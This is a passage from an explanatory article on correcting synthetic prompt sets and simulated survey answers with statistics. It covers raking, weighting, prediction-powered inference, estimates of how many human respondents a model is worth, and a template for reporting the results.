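Weighting costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 50 prompts. The statistician Leslie Kish summarised the loss as an effective sample size:

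$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, Kish's effective sample size is 1,000²/(50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²), or about 679. Unlike the effective sample size in Meng's work, it reflects only the unequal weights, not bias. It is also too high here, because Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally in every group, but failures vary most in the group with the fewest prompts. A direct calculation shows that the estimate is about as precise as one from 439 requests drawn at random, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8% to 6.8%.

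A survey researcher would have to find more people to avoid this loss, but a developer can generate about 190 more prompts for the group, which brings its share to 20% without weights. This works only if the new prompts aren't just rewordings of the first 50. Weights are more useful when the developer can't extend the set or has deliberately overrepresented hard cases.

Post-stratification requires the target share of every cell, and developers often know only the totals for each attribute. Raking works with totals alone. Suppose that 30% of requests should be in languages other than English and 60% should be about life at home. A program first scales the prompts to match the language totals, then scales the result to match the totals for purpose:

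| Kind of prompt | Prompts | After matching language | After matching purpose | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, work | 500 | 437.5 | 298 | 0.61 |
| English, home | 300 | 262.5 | 382 | 1.32 |
| Other language, work | 100 | 150 | 102 | 0.95 |
| Other language, home | 100 | 150 | 218 | 2.05 |

The second step raises the share of other languages to 32%, so the program repeats both steps until all the totals match, which gives the final weights.

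Raking can leave combinations of traits in the wrong proportions. In the imaginary town of care workers and electricians, women electricians were three times as common among the personas as among the residents. Raking on sex and occupation would change nothing there, because the totals for each were already right.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing altogether, because the group's share of the set is zero. The bias remains the missing share times the difference in failure rates. Weighting also can't make prompts more realistic. If the group's invented prompts are too easy, so that the assistant fails on only 6% of them, the weighted estimate is 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 3% = 3.6%, while the true rate is 4.8%.

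Weighting can even increase the error. Hou and Wang give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 30% of one and 70% of the other agree with a statement, so the true average is 50%. A model overstates agreement by 10 points in both groups but simulates too many people from the first. The two errors nearly cancel, so the simulated average is 52%. After weighting corrects the group sizes, the average rises to 60%.

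Song and Hong tried both methods on the million Korean personas they had compared with the April 2026 resident register. Raking on sex, age group and province reduced the total variation distance from 1.81 to 0.73 percentage points. Post-stratification reduced it to zero, as it always does when every cell contains personas. The smallest of the 204 cells had 246. The weights from the two methods ranged from 0.87 to 1.24 and reduced the effective sample size by only about 0.2%. These results need rechecking for a small sample from the collection, because some cells may be nearly empty.

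Finer cells were harder to correct. Using single years of age gave 2,754 cells, 25 of them empty, and raking left a distance of 2.19 points. Weighting on these three attributes doesn't correct occupation, education or anything in the written descriptions. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting on region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias, because weights help only if they are based on attributes related to the answer. For an assistant, the relevant attribute may be what people want or how they type, and no official table gives the distribution of either.

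Some companies have profiles of real customers instead of a table. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) train a classifier to tell simulated profiles from real ones. If the classifier gives a simulated profile a probability *e* of being simulated, the profile's weight is (1 − *e*)/*e*, so the profiles that look most like real customers count the most.

They advise against using the weighted panel if its effective sample size is below 1% of the number of profiles, because a few profiles then determine the result. They also stop if the classifier can tell a random simulated profile from a random real one more than 95% of the time, because the effective sample size then becomes unreliable and can look misleadingly high.

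### Real text for wrong content

Direct instructions can make the form of a request more realistic, as the syntax instructions did for car searches. But they don't include information about what people want or what has happened to them, so some researchers start from text that real people wrote.

*Synthia* describes personas built from Bluesky posts. The team kept English-language users who had posted 100 to 1,000 times over two years, which left about 650,000 people. From these, they drew a random sample of about 3,000. A 27-billion-parameter model then used each person's posts to write a first-person life story. The team compared these personas with Anthology, an earlier collection in which a 70-billion-parameter model had invented the life stories.

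The team matched both sets of personas to the demographics of respondents to two Pew surveys and had models answer the surveys as these people. On one survey, the two sets were about equally far from the human answers. On the other, Synthia's personas, which are based on real posts, had an average distance of 0.38, about 12% closer than Anthology's 0.43. The human baseline was 0.08, so most of the gap remained.

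The life stories improved more. A judging model found at least one contradiction in 18% of Synthia's personas and 63% of Anthology's, compared with 4% of personas that people wrote. The model's labels matched those of human annotators only 69% of the time, but the difference between Synthia and Anthology is large.

The model made things up even when it had real posts to draw on. The posts supported about 58% of the claims in a life story when the model used fewer than 20 posts, and 75% when it used more than 200.

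Because Synthia draws on Bluesky posts, it also leaves out people who post rarely, write in other languages or never joined the platform. The team warns that early users of a platform may be unusual. The posts also show what people say in public, which may be quite different from what they ask an assistant in private.

Conversation logs are closer to what a developer needs. If users have agreed, the developer can take their real requests as seeds and have a model write variations. The topics then come from people, and the model changes only the details or wording. The resulting set still leaves out people who aren't in the logs, such as those who opted out, gave up or haven't used the system yet.

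PersonaFactory uses seeds in this way to vary how requests sound. Of the 1.24 million conversations that Doan and colleagues released, 58% started from WildChat, whose users had agreed to be recorded. The rest started from two collections of model-written prompts. The pipeline has three main steps:

1. Choose a persona. In one part of the collection, the persona has to share the request's language, and the program usually picks one whose description resembles the request. In the other, it picks at random from the whole bank.
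2. Have a model rewrite the user's message in the persona's style, without changing the request. The program hides code, numbers and quotations during the rewrite and restores them afterwards. If the new message is less than half as long as the original, it keeps the original.
3. Generate a new reply from the assistant. If the conversation continues, check that the user's real next message would still make sense, and revise the reply if it wouldn't.

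About three quarters of the rewritten messages make exactly the same request as the original, and nearly all keep its core. A model trained on the rewritten conversations did about as well on ability tests as one trained on the originals, except in mathematics, and adapted its style more to the user. When the team restyled only the user's messages and kept the old replies, the trained model followed instructions less well.

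Doan and colleagues report that emoji and similar markers are too common in their collection because they generated it before introducing a limit on them. They also report that a few major languages dominate and that few personas are unskilled with technology or mix languages. Rewriting made the model-written prompts more varied in style but the real WildChat messages somewhat less so.

The final quality check added another skew by passing 82% of the conversations in the language-matched part and 75% of those in the random-persona part. Private details that WildChat's anonymisation missed can also carry over into the rewritten messages.

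Style rewriting keeps the mix of topics found in WildChat and the other sources. When the program picks a persona at random, a farmer may end up with a programmer's request for help with code. That prompt might be useful for testing whether the assistant understands an unfamiliar style, but it doesn't show what farmers need.

### A small human sample for wrong answers

A small number of real answers can show how far off a model's answers are. In prediction-powered inference, the researcher asks the model to predict everyone's answer and asks some of the same people directly. The researcher then uses the average gap between their real answers and the predictions to correct the rest of the predictions.

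Hou and Wang write the estimator for *n* people who answered and *M* other people for whom only predictions exist:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-\lambda f_i\right)+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}f_j$$

$Y_i$ is a person's real answer, $f_i$ is the model's prediction for that person, and λ sets how much the predictions count. With λ = 0, the estimate is the average human answer.

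Suppose that 50 of 100 customers say they would buy a product. The model's average prediction is 60% for those 100 customers and 62% for another 900. If λ is 0.9, the estimate is (50 − 0.9 × 60) + 0.9 × 62 = 51.8%. The model's overestimate largely cancels out, and the result is above 50% because the model predicts slightly more interest among the other 900 customers than among the 100 who answered.

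The best value of λ depends on the data. In Hou and Wang's example, the variance is 0.25 for the answers and 0.09 for the predictions, and the covariance between them is also 0.09. This gives a λ of 0.9. The variance of the estimate is then 0.00169, compared with 0.0025 for the human answers alone, so 100 human answers combined with the predictions give about the same precision as 148 human answers alone.

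That gain assumes a correlation of 0.6 between individual predictions and answers. When the best λ is used, the variance falls by

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/M}$$

where ρ is the correlation. In the studies of digital twins that Suchecki and Florès cite, the correlation averaged about 0.2. At that level, the 100 answers would be worth only about 104. Repeated predictions for the same customers wouldn't help, because *M* counts people and not the number of times the model runs.

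Tests on real surveys show similarly small gains. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used two data sets with both human and model answers. When every question had the same number of human respondents, the correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6% in one data set and 1.5% in the other. For 66 of the 201 questions, the best λ was zero, so the model's answers were of no use.

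They achieved more by asking people where the model helped least. If $A_q$ is the variance that remains after the model's predictions have done what they can for question *q*, $w_q$ is the question's importance and $c_q$ is the cost of an answer, the best number of respondents is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

A question with four times as much remaining variance should therefore get twice as many respondents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimated the difficulty of new questions from older ones and reduced the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% in total. This is equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer human answers.

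Correcting the overall average can make estimates for particular groups worse. Tigre and Souto describe a study in which such a correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% but reduced it for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7%. A developer who wants an accurate estimate for a group has to correct it with answers from that group's members.

### When some people don't answer

Prediction-powered inference, in the form above, requires the people who answer to be a random sample of the target population. Tigre and Souto's augmented weighting estimator allows some kinds of people to be less likely to answer. It needs a complete list of the *N* people who received an invitation, including those who ignored it. If everyone on the list counts equally, the estimate is

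$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{\mu}(W_i)+\frac{R_i}{\hat{\pi}(W_i)}\left\{Y_i-\hat{\mu}(W_i)\right\}\right]$$

$W_i$ is what the researcher knows about person $i$, including the language model's prediction. $\hat{\mu}(W_i)$ is a statistical estimate of that person's answer, learned from the people who responded. $R_i$ is 1 if the person responded and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{\pi}(W_i)$ is the estimated probability of responding.

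The formula starts with an estimated answer for everyone and adds a correction from the respondents. If a person with a 25% chance of responding does respond, the gap between their real and estimated answers counts four times, to represent them and three similar people who didn't respond. For each person, the researcher fits both statistical models on other people's data, so that no estimate is compared with an answer used to produce it.

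In large samples, the estimate is right on average if either of the two statistical models is right. The confidence interval is less reliable. In Tigre and Souto's simulations, when only the model of people's answers was right, 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 88% to 94% of the time. When both models were wrong, the estimates could be badly biased.

The method also fails if the decision to respond depends on the answer itself. Tigre and Souto took real survey answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and hid some of them. The average error was at most 0.03 points when the chance of hiding an answer depended only on what they knew about the person. It rose to between 5.3 and 5.7 points when that chance depended on the answer, and the confidence intervals then almost never contained the true value.

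User ratings would have the same problem if people mostly rated replies that annoyed them. A developer can avoid this by having someone grade a random sample of replies, because users' reactions then don't determine which replies are graded.

Some people may also have almost no chance of responding. The few who did respond would then be counted hundreds or thousands of times, so Tigre and Souto withhold the estimate if any estimated probability is below 0.001. The method can't estimate these probabilities if the researcher has the answers but no list of invitations.

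They discovered that their own earlier correction had no effect on the result, because its correction term cancelled out exactly. It had seemed to work because the estimate came mostly from the human answers. Anyone testing a correction should therefore check that it gives a better estimate than the same human answers used alone.

### How many people a model is worth

Another way to judge a model's answers is to ask how many randomly chosen people you would need to survey to get an equally accurate estimate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) starts from the problem that generating more simulated answers narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias.

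The method uses the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human average for most questions with known results. Dividing this number by the factor used to widen the intervals gives the number of people the model is worth. On 385 American opinion questions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. When the models simulated pupils answering 412 school mathematics questions, none was worth much more than 20.

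Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a simpler definition and newer models. If *V* is the average variance of one person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error, added up over the answer options, the model is worth

$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

respondents. For a question on which people split 60 to 40, *V* is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that predicts 70 to 30 has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If that were typical, it would be worth 24 people.

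They asked 16 models to estimate the results of 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The models' estimates were worth the answers of between 6 and 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49. These questions came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better. The figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 58, because the two studies used different questions and measured error differently.

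If a model's prediction is as informative as *r* real answers, adding it to *n* real answers with a weight of *r* gives an estimate that is, on average, as informative as *n* + *r* answers. In one check, adding the predictions of a combination of models to 100 real answers gave an estimate as informative as 123. A gain of this size is useful for a survey of 20 people but makes little difference to one of 2,000.

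Adding more models hardly helped, because models tend to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were as informative as 25 people. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. So a developer can't treat agreement between models as evidence that they are right.

Showing the model real survey results helped much more than adding other models. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people on its own and under 33 when combined with 12 other models. When Bang and colleagues showed it the real results for half the survey's questions, it was worth about 50 people on the other half. For groups such as young voters, showing it the overall result for the same question raised its worth from 27 members of the group to 163. A prompt generator might also improve if it saw measured shares for a few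 kinds of request, but the study tested only survey questions.

An average of this kind can't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. On the surveys with the most respondents from populations that are underrepresented online, that model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 people. Bang and colleagues recommend keeping full human samples for these populations, for single questions with high stakes, and for any analysis of how answers to different questions relate.

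### From survey answers to requests

Researchers designed all of these estimators for survey answers, which they can average directly. To apply the estimators to requests, they first have to measure an outcome for each one, such as its topic or whether the assistant's reply failed.

To compare topics, each message needs only a topic label. In the software company's example, the real shares of password, billing and bug messages were 60%, 30% and 10%, and the generated shares were 20%, 30% and 50%. *V* is 0.54 and *G* is 0.32, so the generated set is worth fewer than two real messages for estimating this mix of topics, however many prompts it contains.

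Failures require more work, because the developer has to run the assistant on real requests and have a person grade the replies. An invented prompt can't replace one of these requests, because it has no real outcome to compare with. But the developer could sort real requests by kind and use the assistant's failure rate on invented prompts of each kind to predict how likely it is to fail on a real one.

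In the earlier test, the group's invented prompts were too easy and the weighted estimate of the failure rate was 3.6%. Suppose a person grades replies to 500 real requests, 100 of them from the group, and finds 12 failures in the group and 12 among the rest. The failure rate on these requests is 4.8%, while the average prediction for them is 3.6%. The correction adds the 1.2-point difference to the weighted estimate, raising it to 4.8%.

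But the 500 graded requests would have given 4.8% on their own. Even with the best λ and an unlimited number of other real requests, adding the predictions would make the estimate only as precise as one from about 515 graded requests. The gain is small because the kind of request is a weak predictor of whether a particular reply will fail. An automatic grader that reads each reply could save much more human work if its grades correlated well with people's. Invented prompts are more useful for finding failures than for making this estimate more precise.

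### A reporting template

Whatever corrections a developer applies, later users of the set need to know about them. They also need to know how far the evidence extends. Tigre and Souto found that simulated customers' purchase decisions had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the real people they imitated, but only about 0.39 on a logic puzzle. They tie any approval to one family of questions, model version, prompt, population and date. The same details belong in the record for a prompt set. Here is how the imaginary city benefits office might fill one in:

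| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whose requests the set represents, the period and the unit | Requests that adult claimants in the city would type in the first six months, with each claimant counted once |
| Source | Personas, seed texts, model, instructions and filters, with versions and dates | 1,000 prompts from one model, using census-based personas and 60 questions from helpline callers who agreed to their use |
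| Known gaps | Kinds of people or requests that are absent, rare or unrealistic | No messages about missing attachments; few from people who struggle to type |
| Weights | Target shares and their source, the method, the range of weights and the effective sample size | Minority-language prompts are 25% of the set and 5% of the target; weights are 0.20 and 1.27; effective size is 824 |
| Human check | Which real requests or people the developer compared, who graded them and the result | Caseworkers graded 200 randomly chosen replies from a pilot; 12 failed (95% interval about 3% to 10%), against a prediction of 4% |
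| Permitted use | Decisions the evidence supports, decisions it doesn't, and when to repeat the check | Finding faults and comparing versions before release; not estimating failures for small groups; repeat after any change of model |
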